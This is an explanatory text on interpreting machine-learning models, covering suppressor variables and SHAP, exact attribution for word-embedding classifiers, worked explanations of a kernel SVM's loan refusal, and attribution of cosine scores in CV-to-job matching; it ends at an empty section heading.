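SHAP does not solve the problem. In the second row of the table, channel 1 is 0, channel 2 is −1 and the score is 1. Both channels average 0, so the SHAP formula for a linear model (the weight times the distance from the average) gives 0 to channel 1 and −1 × −1 = 1, the whole score, to channel 2, which has no signal.

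This is the marginal version of SHAP, which draws missing values from the whole population. The conditional version takes the known features into account. It gives each channel ½ because neither reading alone moves the expected score from 0, and the two together raise it to 1.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a similar problem with two features. LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations and both versions of SHAP assign importance to the suppressor. In the table's first row, for example, the channels read 2 and 1, and the nearest point at which the decision changes is 1.5 and 1.5. A counterfactual would therefore change both channels, although changing the noise in channel 2 can't change which hand the person is thinking of. Haufe's correction and a few other methods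 that use the correlations in the training data assign the suppressor zero importance.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of this problem from outside brain research. A disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of the substance that indicates it differs by sex. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so it gives sex a weight. A doctor who sees that weight may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

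*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to hiring. An auditor who finds a weight on sex can't tell from the weight alone whether the model uses sex as a sign of how well someone will work or to remove a difference between the sexes from some other feature.

Under one proposal, an explanation should call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. This rules out suppressors, but if applied to one feature at a time, it also rules out some features that matter. Suppose the outcome is positive when two independent signals have the same sign and negative otherwise. Each signal by itself is unrelated to the outcome, although together they determine it.

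*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses a problem of this kind, in which noise is added to both signals and a third feature records only the noise. The paper's method, PatternLocal, first fits a simple linear model around one case, as LIME does, and then applies a version of Haufe's correction using nearby training data. It gives credit to the two features with signals and almost none to the noise feature, whereas LIME and SHAP give the noise feature substantial credit. PatternLocal needs enough training data close to the case, which may not exist when there are many features.

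For image models, the problem may go beyond suppressors. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs using 4,800 pictures of each. The watermark was on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures for one set of networks, on half of each for another, and on none for a third.

The first set clearly learned to rely on the watermark. Their AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random dog picture above a random cat picture as more dog-like, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative. Five popular explanation methods highlighted the watermark about as strongly for all three sets. The presence of a watermark in a picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave to that area, while whether the watermark was informative in training explained at most 3%. Some of the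 highlighting could be faithful, because a network trained without watermarks may still react to one. But the methods would have given a developer almost no help in finding out which networks had learned the shortcut.

### Explaining the model or explaining the world

A good reply to the criticism about suppressors is that an explanation of a model should describe what the model does. The model in the table subtracts channel 2, so an explanation that left channel 2 out would misrepresent how the model reached the score.

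Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right method depends on the question. They trained a logistic regression on Lending Club loans, ranked each applicant's features by their SHAP values, and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with the average. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they used the marginal ranking. That result is almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal value is exactly how much the replacement changes the log-odds. The drop is also only in predicted risk, and doesn't show that the applicants would become more likely to repay.

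Their second test used gene activity in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a Lasso, which is linear and tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional version found more of the 40 genes because it also gives credit to dropped genes that are correlated with the ones the model kept. A weight of zero can therefore mislead too, because a feature may be closely related to the outcome and get no weight when another feature already supplies the same information.

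Chen and colleagues use the model f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where every feature has an average of 0 and the case to explain has a value of 1 for each feature. The marginal contributions are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ are normally distributed with equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, the conditional contributions are 1, 2.4 and 2.6. The correlation shifts part of the credit from x₃ to x₂, even though the model is the same.

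A refused applicant is asking about the bank's model, so she needs the marginal version of SHAP. Regulation B supports this choice, because a suppressor that lowered her score is a factor the lender actually scored. The surgeon is asking about the brain, so he or she needs Haufe's correction. The conditional version of SHAP can't replace that correction, because it gave the noise channel half of the score in the example above. Neither the weights nor the corrected weights show whether changing a feature would change the outcome in the world, because that requires knowing what causes what.

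### Weights on dimensions without names

Some linear models have features that mean nothing to a person. Dvořáčková, Joachimiak and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining word embeddings with perfect fidelity*, trained a logistic regression to predict from a coronavirus research paper's abstract whether the paper would be cited more than the median. A program called Word2vec first turned each word into a vector of 100 numbers, so that words used in similar contexts had similar vectors. The regression's input was the average of the vectors for the words in the abstract.

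The regression has a coefficient for each of the 100 unnamed dimensions. Someone could rotate all the word vectors and the coefficients together, and every score would stay the same although the coefficients had changed. However, the average is linear, so the score can go back to the words. If v₁ to v_N are the vectors of the N words, w is the list of coefficients and b is the constant, then

w·(v₁ + … + v_N)/N + b = [(w·v₁ + b) + … + (w·v_N + b)]/N

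The left side is the log-odds for the abstract. Each bracketed term on the right is the log-odds the model would give a single word if it were the whole abstract. The abstract's log-odds is the average of these terms. Dvořáčková and colleagues call this method SMER.

Here is a toy version with two dimensions, coefficients (2, −1) and a constant of 1.

| Text | Vector | Log-odds | Share of the abstract's log-odds |
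|---|---|---|---|
| vaccine | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| mouse | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| trial | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| whole abstract | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The shares are exact only in log-odds. The abstract's probability is 82%, while the three words' probabilities average 76%. The shares also don't show how deleting a word would change the score. Deleting "trial", whose share is 0.5, leaves the log-odds at 1.5, while deleting "mouse", whose share is 0, raises it to 2.25. A word raises the score only if its own log-odds is above the average of the other words.

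Dvořáčková and colleagues compared SMER with other methods by deleting up to ten words from the test abstracts, starting with the words each method ranked most important across the whole collection. They plotted the average fall in predicted probability and measured the area under the curve, where a larger area is better.

| Method | Area |
|---|---|
| SMER | 0.50 |
| LIME, averaged over abstracts | 0.48 |
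| SHAP | 0.33 |
| Decision tree imitating the model | 0.27 |
| LIME, combined in another way | 0.26 |
| Random words | 0 |

SMER came first, but averaged LIME was almost as good without any guarantee of exactness. How LIME's results were combined mattered far more than the choice between LIME and SMER. The test evaluated rankings for the whole collection. SMER's exactness for a single abstract follows from the algebra and needs no experiment.

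The other four experiments mostly test whether the model is right about research. On the most recent citations, its AUC for telling the most cited 5% of papers from the least cited 5% was 0.77, against 0.73 for a logistic regression given only which words were present. When trained on pre-pandemic papers and tested on papers from 2020, the model did no better than guessing (AUC 0.47).

Among words that first appeared in 2021 or later, "omicron" scored 0.998. This accurately describes the model, and papers on omicron may well have attracted many citations. But adding the word to an unrelated abstract would normally raise the paper's score without making the paper more influential.

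SMER relies on each word having one fixed vector, but newer language models give a word a different vector in each sentence. If the scoring model averages these vectors, the score still divides exactly among the positions in the text. However, the vector at each position also reflects the surrounding words, so that position's share of the score can't be credited to one word. Dvořáčková and colleagues suggest averaging each word's vectors over all its occurrences, which makes the proof hold again but loses the context. If a non-linear classifier replaces the logistic regression, the abstract's score is generally no longer the average of its words' scores, even with fixed vectors.

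## A support vector machine that scores loan applicants

A support vector machine (SVM) has a fixed weight for each past customer it keeps, whereas a scorecard has fixed points for each feature. The SVM scores a new applicant by how much she resembles those customers, and the natural cut-off is a score of 0.

### The margin

On a chart with debt on one axis and length of credit history on the other, each past customer is a point. The simplest SVM draws a straight line between the customers who repaid and those who defaulted. Many lines might do this, and training picks the one with the widest empty strip around it, called the margin. The score is 0 on the line, +1 at the margin's edge on the repaid side and −1 at its edge on the defaulted side.

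Real customers overlap, so training lets some of them fall inside the strip or on the wrong side of the line, at a price. It looks for the coefficients w that minimise

½|w|² + L(ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξ_N)

The strip is 2/|w| wide, so a small |w| means a wide strip. Each ξ measures how far one of the N customers falls short of the correct edge, and L is a price that the developer chooses. The solution also gives each customer a number α between 0 and L:

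- Customers beyond the correct edge get 0 and drop out of the model.
- Customers exactly on the edge normally get something between 0 and L.
- Customers inside the strip or on the wrong side of the line get L, the maximum.

Those with an α above 0 are the support vectors. The score of a new applicant x is the sum given earlier, α times y times K(s, x) for each support vector s, plus the constant b. (As before, y is +1 for a customer who repaid and −1 for one who defaulted, and K is the kernel.)

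### Three past customers and a new applicant

Suppose a lender's SVM has kept three customers as support vectors. Debt and credit history are measured on scales where 0 is the average. The kernel is exp(−distance²), which is 1 for two identical people and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. The model uses L = 1.5 and b = 0.5. The new applicant has a debt of 0.73 and a credit history of −0.40, so she owes more than average and her credit history is slightly shorter.

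| Customer | Debt | History | Outcome | α | Similarity to applicant | Term in her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | repaid | 1 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| B | 0.98 | 0 | defaulted | 1.5 | 0.80 | −1.20 |
| C | 0.28 | 1.35 | repaid | 0.5 | 0.04 | +0.02 |
| Constant b | | | | | | +0.50 |
| Total | | | | | | −0.18 |

For B, the squared distance is 0.25² + 0.40² = 0.2225, the similarity is exp(−0.2225) = 0.80, and the term is −1.5 × 0.80 = −1.20. The total is below 0, so the lender refuses her.

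The same formula gives scores for the past customers. A and C score 1.00, on the edge of the margin. B scores −0.57, which is on the correct side of the boundary but inside the margin, so B's α is at the limit of 1.5.

### Why a curved kernel has no weights for features

With a linear kernel, K(s, x) is the dot product s₁x₁ + s₂x₂, and the sum can be sorted by feature instead of by customer:

f(x) = (sum of αys₁)x₁ + (sum of αys₂)x₂ + b

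Each bracket is a fixed number. If we keep the α values and b from the table, although retraining would change them, the weight for debt is 0.5 × 0.28 − 1.5 × 0.98 = −1.33 and the weight for history is 0.5 × 1.35 = 0.675. The applicant's score would then be −0.74. We can divide this score by customer, with 0 from A, −1.07 from B, −0.17 from C and +0.50 from b, or by feature, with −0.97 from debt, −0.27 from history and +0.50 from b. A linear SVM is therefore a linear model, and its weights can be misleading in the same ways as those of any other linear model.

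The kernel exp(−distance²) doesn't allow this, because it multiplies the features together:

exp(−distance²) = exp(−(s₁ − x₁)²) × exp(−(s₂ − x₂)²)

The applicant's similarity to B is the product of her similarity in debt, 0.94, and her similarity in history, 0.85. How much a change in debt affects her score therefore depends on her history, and that dependence differs for each support vector, so no single number can serve as the weight of debt.

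### Three explanations of the refusal

The lender could tell her that she resembles B, who defaulted. B's term is the only negative one, and the others add up to +1.02. But this explanation leaves out how she resembles B. It also leaves out that she is fairly similar to A, who repaid, and that B counts 1.5 times as much as A at the same degree of similarity. If B had never borrowed, her score would not have been +1.02, because the lender would have trained a different model.

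A second answer is the gradient, which is how fast the score changes with each feature. With this kernel, each support vector adds −2αyK(s, x)(x − s) to the gradient.

| | From A | From B | From C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | −0.73 | −0.60 | −0.02 | −1.35 |
| History | +0.40 | −0.96 | +0.07 | −0.49 |

A little more debt would lower her score, as expected. Oddly, so would a slightly longer credit history. This is because A and B both have a history of 0, so moving towards 0 makes her more like both, and B has the larger effect on her score. The gradient is exact only for very small changes. If her history rose to 0.50, she would be close enough to C to get the loan.

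The lender could also give her a counterfactual. With a debt of 0.60 instead of 0.73, she would have scored +0.01 and got the loan. This leaves out the other changes that would also have worked:

| Single change | New score |
|---|---|
| Debt from 0.73 to 0.60 | +0.01 |
| Debt from 0.73 to 2.00 | +0.07 |
| History from −0.40 to 0.50 | +0.06 |
| History from −0.40 to −0.75 | +0.04 |

All four are true of the model, but no sensible lender would advise her to take on more debt or shorten her credit history. Those two changes work because they make her unlike any past customer. The three similarities fall towards 0 and leave only b, which is +0.50, so this SVM approves anyone sufficiently different from all its past customers. A lender with thousands of customers would have fewer gaps in its data near its real applicants, but the score from any SVM with this kernel approaches b far from its training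 data.

### Dividing the model among features

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues group the methods for explaining SVMs into simplified copies of the model, local explanations, visualisations and examples. One type of visualisation is the nomogram, a scorecard drawn as a chart. The reader looks up the points for each feature on a scale and adds them up. Jakulin, Mozina and colleagues (2005) drew nomograms for SVMs, using logistic regression to convert the distance from the boundary into a probability. Their method needs a kernel that splits into parts with one or two features each.

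Van Belle, Van Calster and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Support Vector Machines*, started instead from the kernels that people already use and multiplied them out. For a polynomial kernel of degree 2 with two features, this gives

(s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + 1)² = 1 + 2s₁x₁ + 2s₂x₂ + s₁²x₁² + s₂²x₂² + 2s₁x₁s₂x₂

No term involves more than two features, however many features there are. Summing the terms over all support vectors gives a colour bar for each feature and a coloured map for each pair, which together reproduce the score exactly. At degree 3, terms such as x₁x₂x₃ appear, which can't be shown on a flat chart. Van Belle and colleagues leave these out and call the omitted part the rest term. The kernel exp(−distance²) also leaves a rest term if there are three or more features.

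The rest term can be small, or it can be large enough to make the nomogram a poor explanation of the SVM. In one test, the two classes formed two circles, one inside the other, and a third feature was irrelevant. An SVM with a narrow exponential kernel classified every case correctly, but its nomogram matched its classifications in only 41% of the training cases, which is worse than chance. A second SVM with a much wider kernel was just as accurate, and its nomogram matched it closely. On a checkerboard pattern, agreement was 56% for an exponential kernel and 99% for a polynomial one. A developer can therefore sometimes get an SVM that is easier to explain without losing accuracy, but has to check the rest term before showing anyone the nomogram.

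Even a good nomogram is easy to misread. Van Belle and colleagues trained an SVM on German credit data with three features: the applicant's bank account status, the loan's length and its amount. Their nomogram agreed with the SVM on 99% of cases. They then compared applicants who differed in only one feature.

| Change | That feature's own term | Its two interaction terms | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
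| Amount from 10,000 to 15,000 | −3.57 | +0.80 and +0.87 | −1.90 |
| Length from 35 to 50 months | −0.84 | +0.73 and +0.89 | +0.78 |

A longer loan raises this applicant's score, even though the chart for loan length alone shows the opposite trend. Her loan length's interactions with other features outweigh its own term. If she followed the chart and asked for 35 months instead of 50, her score would fall. Each pair of features also needs its own map, so three features need 3 maps and twenty need 190.

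*Structural interpretability in SVMs with truncated orthogonal polynomial kernels* (Soto-Larrosa, Torrado and Huertas, 2026) describes a method called ORCA that avoids the rest term by restricting the kernel. The kernel is built from a fixed set of orthonormal polynomials p₀, p₁ and so on, up to a chosen degree. Orthonormal means that, over a reference distribution, the square of each polynomial averages to 1 and the product of any two different ones averages to 0. Apart from b, the score is then a finite sum of terms c·p(x), where each p is a product of one such polynomial per feature and its coefficient c is the sum of αy·p(s) over the support vectors.

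Because the polynomials are orthonormal, the squares of the coefficients add up to |w|², which training penalizes. ORCA computes the share of |w|² that belongs to each feature, each pair and each larger group. Suppose the coefficients are 3 for debt alone, 1 for history alone and 2 for the two together. Their squares are 9, 1 and 4, so 64% of the model's squared norm belongs to debt, 7% to history and 29% to the interaction. Grouping is necessary because even six features with polynomials up to degree 5 give 46,656 coefficients.

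These shares describe the whole model and could mislead a refused applicant. If the debt polynomial is 0 at her level of debt, it adds nothing to her score, although debt has 64% of the norm. The shares also depend on the reference distribution behind the polynomials, which may not resemble the lender's customers. ORCA is more useful to a developer choosing between models. Soto-Larrosa and colleagues constructed four classification problems on which SVMs predicted about equally well but had very different internal structures, so a developer could not tell them apart by accuracy alone.

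### Explanation vectors

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed using the gradient of the predicted probability to explain a single case, and called this gradient an explanation vector. The sign of each entry shows which way that feature pushes the prediction, and the entry's size shows how strongly.

An SVM gives a score rather than a probability, and Baehrens and colleagues point out that the gradient of the score can point the wrong way far from the training data. This happens in the three-customer model. An applicant with a debt of 2.50 and an average credit history scores +0.35, and her gradient for debt is +0.44, so more debt would raise her score. The gradient describes the model accurately, but not how debt affects risk.

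To avoid this, they explain a copy of the SVM. The copy estimates the probability of each class at a point from the labels the SVM gives nearby training cases, and the explanation vector is the copy's gradient. They tried this on an SVM that distinguished handwritten 2s from 8s, using 100 training images and 100 test images. The copy's labels differed from the SVM's on 2% of the test images. For many of the 2s, the vector showed which strokes to add to make an 8. Some of the 8s never turned into 2s, however far the researchers moved them along the vector.

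The 2% figure means that the copy gives nearly the same labels as the SVM, but its gradients may still be wrong. By construction, the method gives the same explanation vectors for any two SVMs that label every case alike, even if one score climbs steeply where the other is nearly flat. It therefore approximates an explanation of the decision, but doesn't explain the score. It also fails at the centre of a cluster with the other class on both sides, where the gradient is zero although moving either way would change the result.

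Baehrens and colleagues' best evidence for gradients comes from a Gaussian process classifier, a related kernel model that does output probabilities and so needs no copy. They trained it on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict which ones cause mutations, then calculated explanation vectors for another 4,512. Nine of ten substructures that chemists already knew to be harmful ranked near the top of the model's 142 by average gradient. One of them, the epoxide group, had almost no effect in steroids, an exception that matches an established finding in chemistry and that a single list of weights for all compounds would not have shown.

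### Rules that copy the model

A developer can also replace the SVM's formula with a few if-then rules. *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (Martens, Huysmans and colleagues, 2008) describes two ways to get these rules, one of which treats the SVM as a black box. The developer replaces the real outcomes in the training data with the SVM's predictions, often adds artificial applicants that the SVM also labels, and trains an ordinary rule learner or decision tree on the result.

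The other way uses the SVM's internals, such as its support vectors. One such method, SVM+Prototypes, groups the applicants in each predicted class into clusters. It draws a box from the centre of each cluster to the farthest support vector, splits any box that reaches into the other class, and turns the boxes into rules. Every rule includes every feature, and the rules can contradict each other or leave some applicants out. Shakerin and Gupta (2020), in *White-box Induction From SVM Models*, instead start from the most influential support vector, use SHAP to find the features that matter for it, and write a rule that covers it and similar cases. They repeat this until the rules cover all the cases, and report that the rules predict about as well as the SVM.

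Martens and colleagues extracted rules from an SVM trained on the German credit data. The first rule classes an applicant as bad if her current account is overdrawn and she rents her home. The fourth applies to anyone the first three don't cover, and classes her as bad if she has never taken out a loan or has paid back all her loans on time. Martens and colleagues call this rule unintuitive, and warn that such rules can stop a bank from using a model. The rule alone doesn't show whether the SVM treats good borrowers this way or the extraction misrepresented it. A developer could find out by comparing the rule's classifications with the SVM's for the applicants to whom the fourth rule applies.

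The standard measure of how well the rules copy the SVM is fidelity, the percentage of test cases on which both give the same answer. *Comprehensible credit scoring models using rule extraction from support vector machines* (2007), an earlier article by the same group, compared several extraction techniques on public data sets and on medical and credit problems, and found that the rules performed only slightly worse than the SVMs.

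A small loss of accuracy doesn't guarantee high fidelity. If an SVM is right about 80 applicants out of 100 and the rules are right about 79, they could disagree on as many as 41, because they may make their mistakes on different applicants. Even when they agree, the reasons can differ. The rule "refuse anyone with a debt above 0.60" gives the right answer for the applicant in the example, but if her credit history were 0.50, the rule would still refuse her while the SVM would approve her.

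Extracted rules are therefore only approximate explanations as long as the SVM makes the decisions. A lender that used the rules to decide would have an exact explanation of every refusal, but its predictions would be slightly worse. Martens and colleagues lean towards this for banks, whose regulators want models that are easy to understand. There would have to be few rules, though. In an experiment they describe, people answered questions about decision tables faster and more accurately than questions about trees or written rules, but gave far fewer correct answers about larger models in every format.

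### Counterfactuals with room to spare

The counterfactual debt of 0.60 is barely low enough for the applicant to be approved. At 0.61 the lender would still refuse her, so a small error in her records could lose her the loan. Salazar, Denton and Salleb-Aouissi (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models*, address this by requiring the changed applicant to reach a score of +1, the edge of the margin, instead of 0.

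The method looks for the smallest change to an applicant's features that would change the model's decision. The developer sets a penalty for changing each feature, which can be infinite for features that nobody can change, such as family history. Some features, such as whether the applicant owns a home, have to be whole numbers, so the search uses integer programming, a standard technique for finding the best solution when some quantities can't be fractions. The answer is exact, but the method works only for linear SVMs.

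With the linear weights from earlier (−1.33 for debt and 0.675 for history), the applicant could reach a score of 0 by cutting her debt from 0.73 to 0.17. To reach +1, she would have to cut it to −0.58, which is well over twice as large a reduction. At that score, no combined change in her features smaller than 1/|w|, here 0.67, could reverse the approval. This protects her against errors in her data, but not against the lender retraining the model before she applies again.

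For curved kernels, someone can still search for a counterfactual by trying different inputs. Running the model on an input shows exactly whether it changes the decision, but an ordinary search doesn't guarantee finding the smallest change that does. Martens and colleagues suggest using the distance to the nearest support vector as a rough guide, and Salazar and colleagues use the closest support vector as a baseline for their method. In the example, this would be a poor guide because the nearest support vector among applicants who repaid is A, with a debt of 0, while a debt of 0.60 is enough to change the decision.

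### Whether naming a past customer explains anything

With any kernel, the terms of the sum divide a score exactly among past customers. (Shapley values are also exact for any kernel, but they divide the gap between the score and a baseline among features.) *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a review of the field, describes a method that reports the support vectors with the most influence on a case. Shakerin and Gupta measure the influence as αyK, which is the support vector's term in the score. They note that the most influential customer need not be the nearest. An applicant with a debt of 0.45 and an average credit history is closer to A than to B, but A's term is +0.82 and B's is −1.13. The lender still approves her, with a score of +0.26, so the most influential customer's term can have the opposite sign from the score.

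Explaining by example has some merit. Van Belle and colleagues compare it to how doctors decide about a patient from their experience of earlier ones. But a doctor would choose a typical patient, and support vectors are not typical because, as Martens and colleagues note, they lie close to the decision boundary. An ordinary defaulter, with large debts and a short credit history, usually falls well beyond the margin and has an α of 0. Naming that person would make the explanation more convincing but unfaithful, because they played no direct part in the score.

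The customers with the most weight are those the model fits worst. Everyone inside the margin or on the wrong side of the line has an α at the limit, including people who defaulted for reasons that the features don't capture and people whose records are wrong. A list of the most influential customers will tend to have these people near the top. Some methods leave them out. For example, *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) describes SQRex-SVM, which extracts rules only from support vectors that the SVM classifies correctly. This probably gives more sensible rules, but it ignores customers who have as much weight as any in the model. Martens and colleagues mention a related model, the relevance vector machine, which keeps more typical cases. A lender could name those cases faithfully only if it switched to that model.

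Telling the applicant about B could also compromise B's privacy. It would reveal that another customer defaulted, along with that customer's debt and credit history, and a few such details may be enough to identify someone without a name. Making the description vaguer protects B, but then the applicant can't check the comparison. An SVM with a curved kernel also needs its support vectors to calculate any score, so a lender that gives the model to an outside auditor hands over those customers' data too.

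Naming B is most useful inside the bank. An analyst who sees that B contributes −1.20 to the score can look up B's file, check whether the default really happened, and retrain the model if it didn't. The applicant can't do any of this. If the bank's letter told her only that she resembled a defaulter, the bank would probably not meet Regulation B's requirement to give specific reasons, because the letter wouldn't mention any of her features.

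Comparing two past customers can show which feature made the applicant more similar to one than the other. A and B have the same credit history, so she is equally similar to both on that feature (0.85). On debt, her similarity is 0.94 to B and 0.59 to A. Debt is therefore the only reason she is more similar to B, who defaulted, than to A, who repaid, and the lender could tell her this without mentioning either customer. With hundreds of support vectors, however, no single pair would account for the score, and the lender would have to choose which customers to compare.

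## A CV matched to a job by embedding similarity

Staffing agencies that sort thousands of CVs often match them to a job by comparing embeddings. A computer can embed each CV once, store the result, and compute its cosine similarity with each new job's embedding almost instantly. The cosine measures how alike two texts are, much as a support vector machine's kernel measures how alike two borrowers are.

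### From two texts to a ranking

*Semantic Candidate—Job Matching* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the staffing company ManpowerGroup. A language model first rewrites the job description as a short English text under fixed headings, such as role, skills and education, and leaves out salary, dates and soft skills. It rewrites each CV under similar headings. A neural network then produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), averages these lists into one embedding of 768 numbers, and scales it to a length of 1. The cosine of two embeddings of length 1 is their dot product.

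The system ranks candidates both by cosine and by keywords, which are better at catching things like licence codes. It gives each candidate 1/(k + rank) for each ranking, where k is usually 60, and adds the two. Someone who comes first by cosine and tenth by keywords gets 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307, while someone who comes third in both gets 2/63 = 0.0317 and ranks higher. Filters also remove people who live too far away, are unavailable or lack a required certificate. Even a perfect explanation of a candidate's cosine therefore might not show why she missed the shortlist.

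*CONFIT V2* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a CV for an imaginary suitable candidate, then attaches it to the job advertisement before embedding the two together. In one comparison, this raised the share of suitable candidates found in the top 100 from 82.5% to 85.3%. But the job's embedding then depends partly on text the employer didn't write, so a candidate may score badly because their CV doesn't resemble the invented one.

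Yu and colleagues also examined their system's mistakes. They attributed 43% to reasons that nobody could have found in the CV or the job post. In another 33%, the candidate met every requirement but others were stronger. In both kinds of case, an explanation based on the words in the two documents can correctly describe how the model scored the match, but it can't include the employer's real reason.

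### Why the score divides into pairs

Suppose a CV consists of the words "nurse", with the vector (1, 0), and "manager", with the vector (0, 1). The advertisement consists of "matron" (a senior nurse who manages others), with the vector (0.8, 0.6), and "manager". Each text's embedding is the sum of its word vectors, so the CV's is (1, 1) and the advertisement's is (0.8, 1.6). Their dot product is 2.4 and their lengths are 1.41 and 1.79, so their cosine similarity is 2.4/(1.41 × 1.79) = 0.95.

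The dot product of two sums multiplies out into one term for each pair of words. Dividing each term by 2.53 gives a pair attribution, a table that divides the cosine exactly, apart from rounding:

| | matron | manager | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| manager | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

The last column alone doesn't fully explain the score to the applicant. "Nurse" contributed 0.32 for this advertisement only. If the advertisement contained just "manager", "nurse" would contribute 0, and deleting it from the CV would raise the score from 0.71 to 1. The column also doesn't show which word in the advertisement "nurse" matched.

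Shapley values don't help if the two texts are the players. If a missing text is represented by an embedding of all zeros, the dot product is 0 when either text is missing, so the method would credit half of the score to the CV and half to the advertisement, whatever they contained.

The pairs with "nurse" contribute 0.32 to the score, but deleting the word lowers the cosine only to 0.89. The deletion changes the CV's embedding to (0, 1), which reduces the dot product by a third, from 2.4 to 1.6. It also reduces the embedding's length from 1.41 to 1, and dividing by a smaller number makes up for most of the loss. Like SMER's shares of an abstract's score, the table's figures break down the current score and don't predict the effect of deleting a word.

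In a real model, a text's embedding is not a sum of fixed word vectors, so this table can't be computed directly. Opitz and colleagues sort the methods for producing something similar into three families. An employer can build embeddings from parts that people understand, match two sets of word vectors instead of two single embeddings, or keep the existing kind of model and trace its score back to pairs of words.

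### Embeddings with named parts

If the first entry in the toy embeddings stood for clinical work and the second for management, the score would divide into 0.32 for clinical work and 0.63 for management. Opitz and Frank (2022), in *SBERT studies Meaning Representations*, train a model called S3BERT to have blocks of entries with meanings of this kind. For an embedding u made of blocks u₁, u₂ and so on, and an embedding v divided in the same way,

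cos(u, v) = (u₁·v₁ + u₂·v₂ + …) / (|u| |v|)

Each block represents an aspect of meaning, such as negation, quantity or who did what to whom. To train the blocks, Opitz and Frank represent each sentence as a graph of its meaning and compare the graphs one aspect at a time. Training moves the similarity of each pair of blocks towards the similarity of that aspect in the graphs, while keeping the overall score close to the original model's. In an example from Opitz and colleagues, "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" get a similarity of 0.76. The shared concepts raise this score and the different quantities lower it.

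The division among blocks is exact for the retrained model but only approximate for the original. One block holds whatever the named aspects don't cover, and nobody can say what its share means. The ready-made aspects also aren't the ones that matter in recruitment. An employer who wanted blocks for qualifications and seniority would have to find a way to measure each and retrain the model.

When an embedding is built from yes/no questions, each of its entries has its own meaning. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) have a language model answer a list of questions about a text, and the embedding is the list of answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The dot product of two embeddings is the number of questions answered yes for both texts. If a CV has 40 yeses, an advertisement has 90, and they share 30, the cosine is 30/√(40 ×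 90) = 0.5, and each shared yes contributes 1/60 to it. This is easy to understand, but a shared yes to "Does the text mention a time?" counts as much as one to a question about a nursing qualification.

*A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024) chooses the questions by showing a language model two groups of texts and asking for ten questions whose answer is yes for one group and no for the other. The prompt discourages questions with "and" or "or", because otherwise the language model tended to join two conditions instead of finding a deeper difference.

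*Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach at four levels of detail, from 213 questions at the most general to 13,914 at the most specific. More questions make the similarity scores more accurate but leave more shared yeses to read. Going from the third level (3,462 questions) to the fourth improved accuracy only slightly and added a lot of reading. To shorten the list, the method can replace specific questions with a general one that they imply, so a question about a genus of flies becomes one about insects. The score still uses the specific questions.

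Asking a language model thousands of questions about every CV would be slow, so Oda and colleagues train small models to predict the answers from an ordinary embedding, whose dimensions have no names. The score can still be divided exactly among the answers, but a predicted answer may be wrong, and the applicant can't see which words in the CV led to it.

### Matching sets of words

ColBERT, a search method, and BERTScore, a measure of translation quality, keep a separate vector for every token. For each token in text x, they find the most similar token in text y and add up these best matches:

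S(x, y) = sum over tokens t in x of the largest xₜ·yₛ over tokens s in y

ColBERT uses one encoder (the network that produces the vectors) for the query and another for the document. BERTScore matches each token in one text to its most similar token in the other, sums those similarities, and divides by the number of tokens. It then does the same in the other direction and combines the two averages, precision (P) and recall (R), as 2PR/(P + R).

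In the toy example, with the advertisement as the query, "matron" matches "nurse" at 0.8 and "manager" matches "manager" at 1. The ColBERT score is the sum of these two matches, 1.8. If the applicant adds "sailing", with the vector (−1, 0), the ColBERT score doesn't change, because each word in the advertisement still has the same best match. BERTScore falls from 0.90 to 0.72, because it also includes a score for each word in the CV, and "sailing" matches nothing in the advertisement. An employer who doesn't want to penalise applicants for mentioning hobbies should prefer ColBERT's sum.

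The matches still don't show how much each word in the CV adds to the score. "Matron" matches "nurse" at 0.8, but if "nurse" were removed, "matron" would match "manager" at 0.6 instead, and the score would fall by only 0.2.

A more serious problem is that in newer language models, the vector at a word's position also carries information from the surrounding text, which is why SMER's proof fails for them. In a CV that says "reported to the ward manager", the vector at "manager" may also reflect "reported to". A line drawn between "manager" in the CV and "manager" in the advertisement would look convincing, but the similarity might come partly from other words. Opitz and colleagues warn that such alignments can mislead people for this reason.

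The sizes of the matches can also mislead. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that cosines between the token vectors of BERT, an early language model, understate how similar people judge frequent words to be. A match on a common word could therefore look weaker than an equally good match on a rare one.

BERTScore can use the token vectors of an existing model, while ColBERT normally uses encoders trained for the purpose. Both produce a new score, so neither can explain an employer's ranking of people by the cosine between a single CV embedding and a single job embedding.

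### Tracing a cosine back to pairs of words

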